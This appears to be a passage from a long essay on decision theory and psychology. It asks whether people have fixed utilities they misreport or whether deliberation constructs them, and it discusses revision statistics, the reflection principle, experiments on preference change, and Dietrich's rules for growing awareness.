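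The usual suggestion for finding a person's fixed utility is to ask what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and picks cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but flawless reasoning, memory and willpower. He knows everything about how fruit affects his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. His reasoning may still not determine which is better overall, because there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he makes no mistake by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front, so his choices depend on the food's position just as Joe's do.

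They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has failed to get what she wanted. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, regardless of what she says, but Dana has no such ranking for lives in another city.

Their discussion of how Savage revised his answers to Allais's gambles is closer to her case. At first he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble offering a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. No utilities fit both answers. So he redescribed all four options as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that in each pair the options differed only on the first 11. He decided that he would not give up $500,000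 for a 10 in 11 chance of winning $2,500,000, so he reversed his second answer and felt that he had "corrected an error".

As Infante and colleagues point out, Savage gave up his second answer because of how he felt about a third choice. He was entitled to do so, but another person who accepted the same theory might have kept the second answer and given up the first. Savage's thinking made his preferences consistent, but it did not show that he had held those consistent preferences beforehand.

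The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky had done much to discredit expected utility as a description of behaviour, was on both sides of this dispute. In 1979 he and Tversky asserted that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. In 1996 Kahneman criticised Plott for treating rational choice as self-explanatory and using psychology only to explain deviations from it. He compared this to studying illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day.

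Yet Kahneman disagreed with the paper about the inner agent when Sugden sent it to him in 2015. He replied by email that people often know which of their conflicting answers represents them better, and that they tend to trust the answers they give when they are calm, have time to reflect and see the question in a broad frame.

His example was a person who arrives at a theatre and finds she has lost either her ticket or its price in cash. Many people say they would buy a ticket after losing the cash but would not replace a lost ticket. Kahneman and Tversky had informally asked people both questions in a row. People asked about the lost ticket first often switched to buying when asked about the cash, while those asked about the cash first said they would buy in both cases. He took this to mean that people trust the broader view, in which a lost ticket is just lost money.

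Kahneman added that some conflicts cannot be resolved this way. People choose differently between two public health programmes depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost, and when they see both descriptions together they are "dumbfounded". He therefore did not claim that true preferences are complete or consistent. Sugden answered that wherever a person has a stable view about which answer is truly hers, Kahneman still attributes a latent preference to her on that question.

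Another reply does not assume an inner rational agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the paper's targets for defending purified preferences, argued that we can identify some of a person's mistakes from her other attitudes. If she cares about her health, knows what sugar does to it and regrets every binge, we can say that she would choose fruit if she were rational, without supposing that a rational agent inside her has already chosen it. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) responded that Hausman does not fully share the approach they were criticising. His idea suggests defining a person's corrected preferences more generally as those of the coherent person most similar to her.

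That definition doesn't assume any hidden psychology, but it may not give a single answer. Dana could restore coherence by changing either her value for the job or her probability of staying. If the two changes are equally small, two different coherent people are equally similar to her. The reply therefore supports the claim that she made an error, but it doesn't identify the fixed utility she was supposed to have misreported.

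### Noise and news in revisions

The report-error view also makes predictions that can be tested without settling what a true preference is. Economists faced a similar problem with official statistics. A government publishes an early estimate of a quarter's economic growth and revises it several times as more data arrive. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, described two extreme possibilities. The early figure may be the later one plus a measurement error, in which case the revision removes noise. Or it may be the best forecast of the later figure from the data then available, in which case the revision adds news.

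To apply this to evaluations, suppose Dana quickly rates a large number of outcomes and then thinks about each at length. Her considered evaluations have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, so they typically lie about 10 points from the mean (the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance). Assume also that all the quantities follow bell curves.

If each first evaluation is the considered one plus an independent error with a variance of 25, first evaluations have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125. The revision is the same error with its sign reversed. Plotting revisions against first evaluations gives a line with a slope of

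−25 / 125 = −0.2.

On average, a fifth of the distance between a first evaluation and the mean is error. A first evaluation of 80 is 30 above the mean, so it should fall by 6, to 74. This happens because extreme reports are more often ones in which error pushed the number away from the mean. For the same reason, an option that somebody picks for its high estimate tends to disappoint.

Suppose instead that the first evaluations are rational forecasts with a variance of 75, and that further thought adds an independent amount with a variance of 25. The considered evaluations again have a variance of 100. But you can't tell from a first evaluation whether the added amount will be positive or negative, so a first evaluation of 80 is as likely to rise as to fall.

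| | First evaluation is the considered one plus error | First evaluation is a rational forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of first evaluations | 125 | 75 |
| Variance of considered evaluations | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of revisions | 25 | 25 |
| Slope of revision on first evaluation | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average revision when the first evaluation is 80 | −6 | 0 |
| Average revision when the first evaluation is 20 | +6 | 0 |
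| Average revision when the considered evaluation is 80 | 0 | +7.5 |

The revisions are equally large in both columns, so their size doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The columns differ in whether the first evaluation predicts the direction of the revisions, and in whether the evaluations become more or less spread out. The last row shows the average first evaluation for outcomes with a given considered evaluation. If first evaluations are forecasts, outcomes with a considered evaluation of 80 had a first evaluation of 72.5 on average, because a cautious forecast stays closer to the mean than the value it forecasts.

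Dana's one evening is too little evidence to choose between the columns. After a first answer of 70, the error column predicts an average fall of 4 and the forecast column predicts no change, with a typical variation of 4 or 5 points either way. Her fall of 12 would be unusual under both. With a hundred pairs of evaluations, the estimated slope would typically be off by only about 0.05, which is accurate enough to distinguish −0.2 from zero.

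Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to American growth figures between 1976 and 1982 mostly reflected news rather than measurement error. The standard deviation of growth before adjusting for inflation rose from 4.0 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the latest. Earlier figures did not predict later revisions in most cases, and neither did interest rates or share prices known at the time. The exception was one small revision, which tended to be upwards. They had data for only 28 quarters and warned against reading too much into some of these tests.

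By contrast, early figures for the money supply behaved more like noisy measurements. One suggested explanation is that officials prepared the money and growth figures differently. For many components of the first detailed growth estimate, statisticians had data for only two of the quarter's three months, and they used judgement to fill the gap. The Federal Reserve both controlled and measured the money supply, so it may have been reluctant to use judgement to adjust its figures.

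People evaluating outcomes also have to fill gaps. Even if Dana has not yet thought about her partner's work, she can allow for the kinds of things she usually overlooks. Her first number is a rational forecast only if that allowance is right on average. An adviser who hears her say 80 needs to know which column applies, because he should treat it as 74 if it is the error column and keep it at 80 if it is the forecast column.

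### Why a coherent person cannot foresee the direction

The slope in the forecast column is zero because a reasoner who can foresee a revision should make it now, a rule that logical inductors approach in the long run. If Dana knew that the outcomes she first rated 80 ended at 74 on average, she would rate them 74 from the start.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general rule of this sort for probabilities, which he called the Reflection Principle. As Pettigrew (2018) explains it in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a person's present probabilities should equal her expectation of her future ones. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A gambler's wealth is a martingale if all his bets are fair, because his expected wealth after the next bet equals his current wealth.

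Pettigrew proves a version for values. It applies to a person who regards her own utilities as estimates of an objective utility, and who thinks that which objective utilities are correct is independent of what state the world is in. His example is Effie, who is 20 and considering joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life has an objective utility of 9 or of 1, so she values enlisting at 5. By 30 she will have come either to admire soldiering or to disapprove of it. If she admires it, she will be 90 per cent confident in the 9 and will value enlisting at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she disapproves, she will be 90 per cent confident in the 1 and will value it at 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks the two futures equally likely, so her expected future value for enlisting is 5, the same as her present value.

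Effie can be certain that her evaluation will change and still have no reason to change it now. The example also shows why considered evaluations vary more than forecasts. At 20 she gives a middling number, and by 30 she will give a much higher or much lower one.

Reflection has exceptions. A person who has just swallowed magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will be almost sure she is floating in space, but this should not make her more confident of it now. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker rule, which applies only if the later opinions are rational and the person will reach them from her present ones by a rational process. So a predictable fall in Dana's ratings does not always mean that her first rating was faulty. If she knows that she gets gloomy at night and that gloom lowers her ratings, she may reasonably trust the rating she gave at six.

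Even the weaker rule is doubtful when a person's values change for no particular reason. Franklin prefers to give to health charities, but he has watched his relatives come to favour education as they age and expects to do the same. He considers both preferences reasonable, and the shift between them too. Pettigrew doubts that Franklin must adopt the later preference today. But this shift is a change of taste, and Dana's tastes stay the same during her evening.

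The rule extends to any number of stages. Researchers who want to write people's utility functions as computer programs have suggested giving each evaluation a level of deliberation. Level 0 is a momentary intuition, and each further level takes ten times as much work, with level 1 equivalent to 10 hours of a strong researcher's time and level 3 to 1,000. Dana's evening would not reach level 1. Her level 0 evaluation should equal what she then expects her evaluation to be, on average, at every higher level. If she revises rationally, the spread of her evaluations should grow from level to level, and knowing how she revised at one level should not help anyone predict how she will revise at the next.

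Forecasters often fail this last test. The economist William Nordhaus, cited by Mankiw and Shapiro, found in many fields that one revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, because forecasters correct their errors too gradually. Dana's two falls in a row fit that pattern. This happens often enough by chance, but if her revisions usually followed one another in the same direction, she would be revising too gradually. Independent reporting errors produce the opposite pattern. If the second report is unusually low, the first revision is a fall and the next is probably a rise. If the errors all have the same variance, the correlation between successive revisions is −0.5.

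Other people may foresee a revision that the person making the evaluation cannot. Suppose Jane estimates what Bob would think at level 4, and expects it to differ from his first intuition in ways that will eventually be obvious to him. Even if she is right, Bob need not be irrational, since she may know something he doesn't. Dana's friend, who knows that three in four partners find work in the new city, can predict that learning this will raise Dana's figure. A fair test of whether someone forecasts rationally can therefore use only what that person knew at the time. Jane may also be attributing her own opinions to a more thoughtful Bob.

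### Asking the quick question many times

An observer can also tell the two explanations apart by asking Dana the quick question repeatedly. If the errors in her quick answers are independent and have a variance of 25, the average of 25 answers has an error variance of 1. On the simple report-error view, this average should be within a point or so of her considered evaluation, so an evening's thought would have no advantage over 25 quick answers. However, her errors are unlikely to be independent if she remembers her earlier answers.

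Averaging does not bring in effects that she has neglected every time. If none of her quick answers takes account of her partner's work, they may average 70 with great precision while her considered evaluation is 58. In general, suppose her first evaluation is a forecast that further thought will change by an amount with a variance of 25, and she reports this forecast with an error that also has a variance of 25. The average of n quick answers will then differ from her considered evaluation with a variance of

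25 + 25/n.

This starts at 50 for a single answer and cannot fall below 25, however many times she answers. The remaining gap measures how much the thinking contributed.

In practice, her quick answers may not all be based on the same effects. She might think of the salary on one occasion and her father on another, and some of the variation between her answers would then come from this difference. Averaging would then include more of the effects, but it would still give no weight to those that never come to mind quickly, and it might weight the others by how readily she thinks of them instead of by how much they matter.

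### Patterns that more than one explanation can produce

Real first evaluations are probably forecasts reported with some error, as in the last calculation. There the forecasts have a variance of 75 and the errors 25, so first evaluations have a variance of 100, the same as considered ones. Comparing the variances would therefore not reveal either the errors or the newly considered effects. The slope of revision on first evaluation is −25/100 = −0.25, and a first evaluation of 80 falls by 7.5 on average, even though half the variance of her revisions comes from newly considered effects. An observer who stopped at the negative slope would wrongly conclude that thinking only removes errors. To detect the newly considered effects, he would have to plot revisions against considered evaluations, where pure error gives a slope of 0 and this mixture gives +0.25.

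Systematic neglect produces predictable revisions without any random error. If Dana always overlooks bad effects worth 5 points, her evaluations will fall by 5 on average, whatever they were at first. The slope is then 0, as it is for a rational forecast, so only the average revision reveals her neglect.

Neglect is harder to detect when it depends on how attractive an outcome is. Perhaps she first thinks of the benefits of good outcomes and the drawbacks of bad ones, so she exaggerates in both directions. Suppose she reports 1.25 points for every point by which a fair forecast differs from 50. She then says 80 when the fair forecast is 74. If fair forecasts have a variance of 80 and further thought adds an amount with a variance of 20, her first evaluations have a variance of 1.25² × 80 = 125, and the slope is −0.2. These match every number in the error column of the table, although she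 has made no random errors and has only overlooked some effects. Repeating the quick question would distinguish the two explanations, because her exaggeration would stay the same from one answer to the next, unlike random errors.

A defender of fixed utilities can also explain the pattern in the forecast column. If Dana's quick answers are accurate and a long evening confuses her, the errors are in the considered evaluations. It will then be impossible to predict her revisions from her first answers, and her later answers will be more spread out. A third evaluation a week later would help to test this explanation. It should move back towards the first if the evening only confused her, and stay near the second if she had noticed something real.

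None of these comparisons can establish that a fixed utility exists, because revisions can be unpredictable even when the numbers are not estimates of anything. If dealers in rare stamps are skilled, nobody can predict whether a stamp's price will rise or fall relative to other investments, yet the stamp need not have a true value that its price is approaching. On the open-ended view, Dana's evaluations could behave the same way. A slope of zero would therefore count against the simple report-error view, but it would not favour the forecast view over the open-ended one.

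A slope of −0.2 would not establish a fixed utility either. The calculation treats her considered evaluation as correct, but it is only the number she had reached when she stopped. Mankiw and Shapiro had a similar difficulty with growth, although they knew what the statisticians were trying to measure. They used the figures available in February 1985 as their "final" ones and left out the most recent quarters because statisticians might still revise those substantially.

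## What experiments on deliberation show

Most researchers have studied choices about snacks, mugs and small gambles, because they can put these to the same person dozens of times in an hour. Giving hundreds of people a real job offer and following each through an evening of thought would be slow and expensive. The experiments give fairly good evidence that valuations change while people think, but much weaker evidence that further effects are the reason, because these choices have few further effects that people care about.

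### Contradictory answers about gambles

Some of the best evidence that people have stable preferences but report them with error comes from pairs of gambles. In one pair, the safer gamble gives a 35 in 36 chance of 9 points and otherwise 2 points, while the riskier one gives an 11 in 36 chance of 27 points and otherwise 1 point. Both are worth about 9 points on average. Many people choose to play the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971, finding that 46 per cent of their 1,038 pairs of answers conflicted.

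Random error can produce conflicts, but only in certain patterns. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a share q of people really prefer the safer gamble, and that everyone makes independent errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the proportion of cases in which the safer gamble comes out ahead on both questions, and d the proportion in which the riskier one does. Let b be the proportion in which people choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher, and c the proportion with the opposite conflict. The model then implies

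q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side is at most 0.25, when q is 0.5. In the 1971 data, a, b, c and d were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.460, which makes the right side 0.29. No value of q fits, so stable preferences with this kind of error cannot explain the answers.

Those gambles were imaginary. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, tested whether that mattered. They paid all participants a flat fee. One group answered questions about imaginary gambles. For another group, the experimenters settled each gamble by drawing numbered balls and awarded points that could not be exchanged for anything.

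| | Imaginary gambles | Gambles played for points |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 134 | 141 |
| Chose the safer gamble | 67% | 60% |
| Priced the safer gamble higher | 40% | 50% |
| Chose the safer but priced the riskier higher | 34% | 25% |
| Chose the riskier but priced the safer higher | 7% | 14% |

People contradicted themselves about as often in both groups, but the contradictions were less lopsided when the gambles were played. A statistical test rejected the error model for the imaginary gambles but not for the played ones. Berg and colleagues think points gave people a way to keep score, and so something definite to want.

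This favours the report-error view, though less strongly than it might seem. The model has three adjustable numbers, and each group's data contain only three independent proportions, so a close fit is often easy to get. For the played gambles, the estimated error rates were zero in choosing and 39 per cent in pricing, where pure guessing would give 50 per cent. Playing the gambles also gave people feedback, as Plott's repeated auctions did. The researchers did not vary how long people thought, so the experiment bears on whether a stable preference can lie behind conflicting answers, but not on what happens to that preference during deliberation.

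### Ratings before and after a choice

Since the 1950s, psychologists have had people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate them all again. Ratings tend to rise for the chosen items and fall for the rejected ones. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uneasy about rejecting something just as good and relieve the feeling by persuading themselves that it was worse.

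In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that fixed values can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone values two biscuits at 55 and 45 but by chance rates both at 50. She will probably choose the better one, and on average her second ratings will be 55 and 45. The ratings have moved 10 points apart although the biscuits' value to her hasn't changed. To measure this effect, Chen and Risen added a comparison group who rated the items twice before choosing.

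Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, used this design with 123 people and pictures of 108 sweet snacks. Ratings of chosen and rejected snacks moved apart by 5.0 points on average among the 65 people who made their choices between the first and second ratings, and by 2.6 points among the 58 who chose after both. So rating error can account for about half of the apparent change, and the other 2.4 points need another explanation. The first group was a few years younger on average, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change* reports the same kind of difference when each person made some choices before the second rating and others after it.

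Lee and Daunizeau attribute the remaining change to thinking before the choice, not to self-justification after it. Ratings moved further when people were confident in their choice, whereas if people were relieving unease, ratings should have moved furthest after choices they felt unsure about. Ratings also moved further when people had been unsure of their first ratings, and *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* reports the same result for three-way choices.

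The second of these links is weak evidence, because someone who is unsure of a rating probably also gives a noisier one. In Lee and Daunizeau's data, this link was not significantly stronger in the main group than in the comparison group. The link with confidence was significantly stronger in the main group, but only just (p = 0.049).

In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people chose between items they could not see. Their ratings of the items then changed by only 0.07 on the scale used, compared with 0.38 after ordinary choices in another of the team's studies. People cannot weigh items they cannot see, so the act of choosing seems to have little effect on ratings by itself.

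Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, turned this account into a model close to the forecast view. A person starts with a rough estimate of each option's value and some uncertainty about it. If she puts in an amount of effort z, two things happen:

- The precision of each estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance, rises by βz.
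- Each estimate shifts by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of γz.

The numbers β and γ measure how much her effort achieves. She cannot foresee the direction of the shift, just as a coherent person cannot foresee the direction of her own revisions. But she can foresee that the options will probably move apart. If two foods start level and thinking typically shifts each by 10 points, the expected gap afterwards is

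2 × √(γz/π) = 2 × √(100/π) ≈ 11 points.

She will then choose whichever food is ahead, so on average the chosen food will have gained on the rejected one, although she had no reason to expect either to rise. If one food starts 10 points ahead, the same thinking raises the expected gap only to 14, with a 24 per cent chance that she changes her mind. If it starts 50 points ahead, thinking will almost certainly not change her choice. In the model, she puts in the amount of effort that best balances added confidence against the burden of thinking.

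Lee and Daunizeau tested this on 41 people, who rated 148 foods and chose between them in pairs. People decided faster, and reported less effort, when their first ratings of the two foods were further apart and when they were surer of those ratings. The researchers also fitted the model to each person's confidence, changes of mind and changes in ratings, and the fitted model predicted decision times and reported effort better than chance. These results support the idea that people think harder when thinking is more likely to change their choice. The model also assumes that the revisions are unpredictable, which these results do not show.

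### Memory and the time it takes to choose

People take longer to choose between two snacks they value about equally. They also take longer to judge whether a cloud of flickering dots is mostly blue or mostly yellow when the colours are nearly balanced. With the dots, the extra time provides more evidence because new dots keep appearing. But a picture of a chocolate bar stays the same however long someone looks at it, so any new evidence about how much she wants it has to come from her own mind.

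Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, suspected that it comes from memory. They scanned the brains of 30 people as they made both kinds of decision. People need the hippocampus to remember events and to imagine future ones in detail. Its activity increased with decision time, and more so for snacks than for dots. This held after the researchers accounted for how close the options were.

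They then compared six patients with amnesia, caused by damage to the hippocampus and the area around it, with 14 healthy people of similar age and education. The two groups did equally well with the dots, but the patients took almost twice as long with the snacks, and their choices agreed less with their earlier ratings. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* reports a related inconsistency in patients with hippocampal damage, who sometimes chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

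If people chose only by looking up stored values, damage to the hippocampus should matter less, because earlier research suggests that simple associations between an object and its value do not depend on it. These results therefore support the idea that people work out at least part of a value when they need it, but they do not show how. A person might remember the last time she ate the snack, imagine eating it now, or compare it with the alternative. Imagining eating it would be a small forecast of the kind the forecast view describes. The study also had only six patients, and their choices still broadly followed their ratings, so they had some sense of what each snack was worth to them.

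### Do values change from one snack to the next?

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the snack choices of the 30 people in the scanner. Each person first stated how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices between two snacks, with each snack appearing seven times. They chose the snack they had valued more highly only 64 per cent of the time.

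That figure might come from momentary slips, from stated values that were wrong from the start, or from values that changed during the session. To separate these explanations, the researchers first predicted each choice from the person's choices about other pairs. For 26 of the 30 people, these predictions were more accurate than predictions from the stated values. So momentary slips alone don't explain the figure, but people might still have had fixed values that they misstated.

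The researchers then applied a simple rule that raises the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount after each choice and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18. The updated values predicted later choices better than the stated values did. They also predicted how long people took to choose, although the researchers had not used those times to calculate them.

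This improvement could also occur if people's values were fixed but they had misstated them. If crisps are really worth $2 to someone who said $1.50, she will choose them often, and each choice will move the rule's figure closer to $2. The researchers therefore also ran the rule backwards, from the last choice to the first, and found that it worked significantly better forwards. If a person's values were fixed and her errors were independent, the order of her choices would carry no information, and the rule should work equally well in both directions.

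A second test used the 60 pairs of snacks that each person saw twice. People were more likely to make the same choice again when the two occasions were close together. If values were fixed and errors were independent, the interval should make no difference.

The order test gave the same result in another group's snack data, but not in a third data set, in which 31 people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues suspect that the alternation interfered.

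The values may change because a person's frame of mind lasts longer than a single choice. Seeing a picture of chips may make her notice that she wants something salty, and she will then value salty snacks more for the next few minutes. In a model of this process, each new impression of a snack's value resembles the last one, and when the snack reappears, the impressions continue from where they stopped. Simulated choices from this model showed the same order effect as people's actual choices.

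But in the model, a snack's momentary value always fluctuates around the value the person originally stated. A defender of the report-error view can therefore accept the model and say that each snack has a fixed utility, with errors that last for minutes rather than disappearing after each answer. The order test rules out independent errors around a fixed value, but not persistent ones. People may also have remembered and repeated their choices from a few minutes earlier, or become hungrier, and neither would involve learning something about a snack by thinking about it.

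### The order in which reasons come to mind

Students who owned a mug wanted more than twice as much for it as other students thought it was worth. *Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) explains this kind of gap with query theory. According to the theory, people decide what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, and answering the early ones makes it harder to think of answers to the later ones. An owner first asks why she should keep the mug, while someone without one first asks why she should keep the money.

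Johnson and colleagues had people list their thoughts while they decided on a price. Owners and non-owners thought of different things in a different order, and these thoughts predicted their prices. When the researchers reversed the order in which each group considered these things, the gap between the groups' prices disappeared. This supports the idea that people consider only some of what matters to them at any moment, and it suggests that what they think of first affects what they miss.

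Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, describes another possible cause of the price gap, proposed by Weaver and Frederick. Someone who values a mug at $1 and believes it sells for $3 will not pay more than $1 for it, but would feel foolish selling it for much less than $3. Weaver and Frederick repeatedly found no gap when people's valuations matched the price they expected the mug to fetch. If they are right, owners and buyers may value the mug equally and differ only in what they consider a good deal. That does not explain why changing the order of the questions should remove the gap, so query theory still has some support.

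### When thinking seems to make evaluations worse

In an experiment Wilson and Schooler published in 1991, students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for preferring certain university courses also moved away from expert opinion.

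Wilson and Schooler concluded that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match. But expert opinion is a doubtful guide to which jam a student likes. A later study by Wilson and other colleagues used a better standard, the person's own satisfaction. Students who had explained their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less pleased with it a few weeks later than students who had not.

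Other psychologists made the stronger claim that people choose better among complicated options after being distracted than after thinking consciously. In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues reported a large replication attempt and a meta-analysis that found no reliable advantage for distraction. The jam study compared two kinds of conscious judgement, so this result does not overturn it. But explaining a feeling differs from working out what an outcome would lead to, so the jam study gives Dana only limited reason to distrust her evening's thought.

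### Listing outcomes and then choosing again

A recent experiment comes closer to what Dana did. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026), 51 people chose one gamble from each of eight pairs. They then imagined playing each pair repeatedly, typed the results that came to mind for two minutes, and chose again. The 46 people included in the analysis chose the riskier gamble 44 per cent of the time before this exercise and 51 per cent afterwards.

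One pair offered £2 for certain or a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of £101 and otherwise £1, which is also worth £2 on average. Before typing, 52 per cent chose the gamble, and afterwards 70 per cent did. A likely reason is that people typed rare results too often. The line Spicer and colleagues fitted to the responses implies that a result with a 1 per cent chance made up about 11 per cent of them. If £101 came up that often, the gamble would be worth about £12 on average.

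This bias appeared over the whole two minutes but not in people's first responses. Longer thought therefore gave them a less accurate picture of the gambles, even though the correct probabilities were on the screen. Dana had no probabilities to check against, so if she had spent her evening listing everything that might follow from the job, she could easily have given remote possibilities too much weight just by including them.

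The experiment had no comparison group that chose twice without typing anything. Spicer and colleagues found no shift towards risk in older data from people who had faced the same gambles repeatedly, but those data came from different people and procedures.

The participants also listed only the prizes they could see, not what winning £101 would lead to. Neither the experiments described here nor Bond and colleagues' study of internships had people value an outcome, list its further effects and then value it again.

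In a simple, direct test, people would rate several outcomes, some with many further effects, such as a job in another city, and some with few, such as a snack. One group would then list each outcome's further effects, another would describe the outcome itself for the same length of time, and a third would do something unrelated. Everyone would then rate the outcomes again. Ordinary rating error should be similar in all three groups. If considering further effects causes the revisions, the first group should revise its ratings more than the others, especially for the job. Its ratings should also rise when people list mostly welcome effects and fall when they list mostly unwelcome ones.

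## Further effects that no one had thought of

By ten o'clock Dana has allowed for the chance that her partner will find no work. The next morning she thinks of an effect she had not considered. Her sister has a serious illness, and the council has approved Dana to care for her sister's young son during any long hospital stay. The approval lapses if Dana leaves the county. She has known this rule for years but had never connected it with the move.

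She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her nephew will need her. Taking the job and then being unable to take him in would be worth only 18 to her. If he never needs her, she sees no reason to change her 58. The job is now worth

0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 18 = 50.

If Dana had instead read that employers in the new city were laying people off, she would have given more weight to a possibility she had already considered. She had not considered her nephew's case. In decision theory, a person's awareness is the set of possibilities she has thought of. Being unaware of a possibility differs from giving it a probability of zero, which requires considering it and ruling it out. The usual rule for learning from evidence redistributes probability among the possibilities a person has already thought of, and it doesn't cover what to do when she thinks of a new one.

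### Dietrich's three rules

*Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theory to people whose lists change. Its model covers both radical unawareness, as when someone cannot imagine a flavour she has never tasted, and ordinary unawareness, like forgetting to ask how salty a dish will be. Dana's unawareness is the ordinary kind.

He starts with all the outcomes and states that an all-knowing observer would distinguish. In a given situation, which he calls a context, a person sorts some of them into groups and treats each group as a single outcome or state. Her picture may be too coarse or too narrow. If a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island, his picture is too coarse if he considers a tsunami but not the direction it might come from, and too narrow if he never thinks of tsunamis. Awareness grows when the groups become finer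 or cover more possibilities. Savage's small-world states were also groups of finer states, but his groups never changed.

Within each context, the person maximises expected utility over the outcomes and states she currently conceives. Dietrich adapts Savage's postulates to connect her preferences in different contexts. For example, if two acts have the same results whenever it is dry, her preference between them should not change when she starts to distinguish 17 kinds of dry weather. He proves that a person satisfies his six postulates exactly when she maximises expected utility in every context and revises her numbers by three rules:

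- **R1.** Outcomes that she conceives both before and after keep their utilities, apart from a change of scale. Utilities of 0, 40 and 100 may become 10, 30 and 60, because the middle outcome is still two-fifths of the way from the worst to the best.
- **R2.** Events that she conceives both before and after keep their probabilities in the same ratio. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 may become 0.32 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 for something new.
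- **R3.** There are enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, whose probabilities never change. She may not be thinking about ten tosses of a fair coin, but whenever she does, she gives ten heads a probability of 1 in 1,024.

R3's technical purpose is to let Dietrich measure probabilities without requiring, as Savage does, that a person conceive of infinitely many states at once. She only has to be able to think of more coin tosses when a finer comparison requires them. If her awareness never changes, Dietrich's theorem reduces to Savage's.

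### What the rules allow when an outcome splits

"Taking the job" has split into two outcomes for Dana, one in which her nephew needs her and one in which he doesn't. R1 applies only to outcomes that stay the same, so it doesn't limit how the utilities of these two compare with the 58 she gave the original outcome. She could value both below 58 or both above it.

Dietrich also describes a stricter condition, which a person meets if she has what he calls classical utilities. Her utilities then fit Jeffrey's averaging formula even when she has not yet thought of a coarse outcome's finer parts. If Dana's utilities were classical, her original 58 would already have included the case in which she has to take in her nephew. That case has a 20 per cent chance and is worth 18 to her. The case in which nobody needs her to take him in would have to be worth 68, since 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 18 = 58. But she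 values that case at 58, because it is the life she had been picturing all along. Dietrich doubts that anyone with limited awareness would have classical utilities, because she would have to evaluate a coarse outcome as if she already knew its finer parts.

In Jeffrey's theory, her move from 70 to 58 showed that her earlier numbers were incoherent or incomplete. But under Dietrich's rules, she can move from 58 to 50 and be fully rational both at ten o'clock and the next morning.

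R1 allows utilities to change scale between contexts. With two contexts, we can always rescale one set of utilities to match the other, since utilities have no natural unit. With three, this can fail. Suppose someone is comparing raffle prizes. On Monday she considers a cheap and a good bicycle, and a cheap and a good camera, and her choices among gambles show that the step from cheap to good is worth the same for both. On Tuesday she considers bicycles and guitars, and again the steps are equal. On Wednesday she considers cameras and guitars, and the step is worth twice as much for cameras. No single set of utilities fits all three days. Yet she obeys R1, because any two of the days have only two prizes in common and she always prefers the good one to the cheap one. This is why Dietrich finds that growing awareness can force people to revise utilities as well as probabilities.

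The difficulty disappears if the same two outcomes of unequal value appear in every context, because they can serve as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water. Dana set 0 and 100 at the worst and best futures she could imagine when her friend asked, so they may not be fixed in this way. If failing her nephew had seemed worse than anything she had meant by 0, she would have had to give it a negative number or move the zero.

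### Whether only probabilities change

Other theories of growing awareness keep utilities fixed. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) observe that ordinary learning rules out some possibilities, while the rest keep their relative probabilities. They propose that growing awareness should work in reverse, with the probabilities of the old possibilities all falling by the same proportion to make room for the new ones. R2 is closely related to this rule.

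In one model, a state specifies which outcome each available act would have, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Columbus, for example, could not have listed a new continent among the possible results of sailing west. People can also discover new acts, or new links between acts and outcomes they already know. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water.

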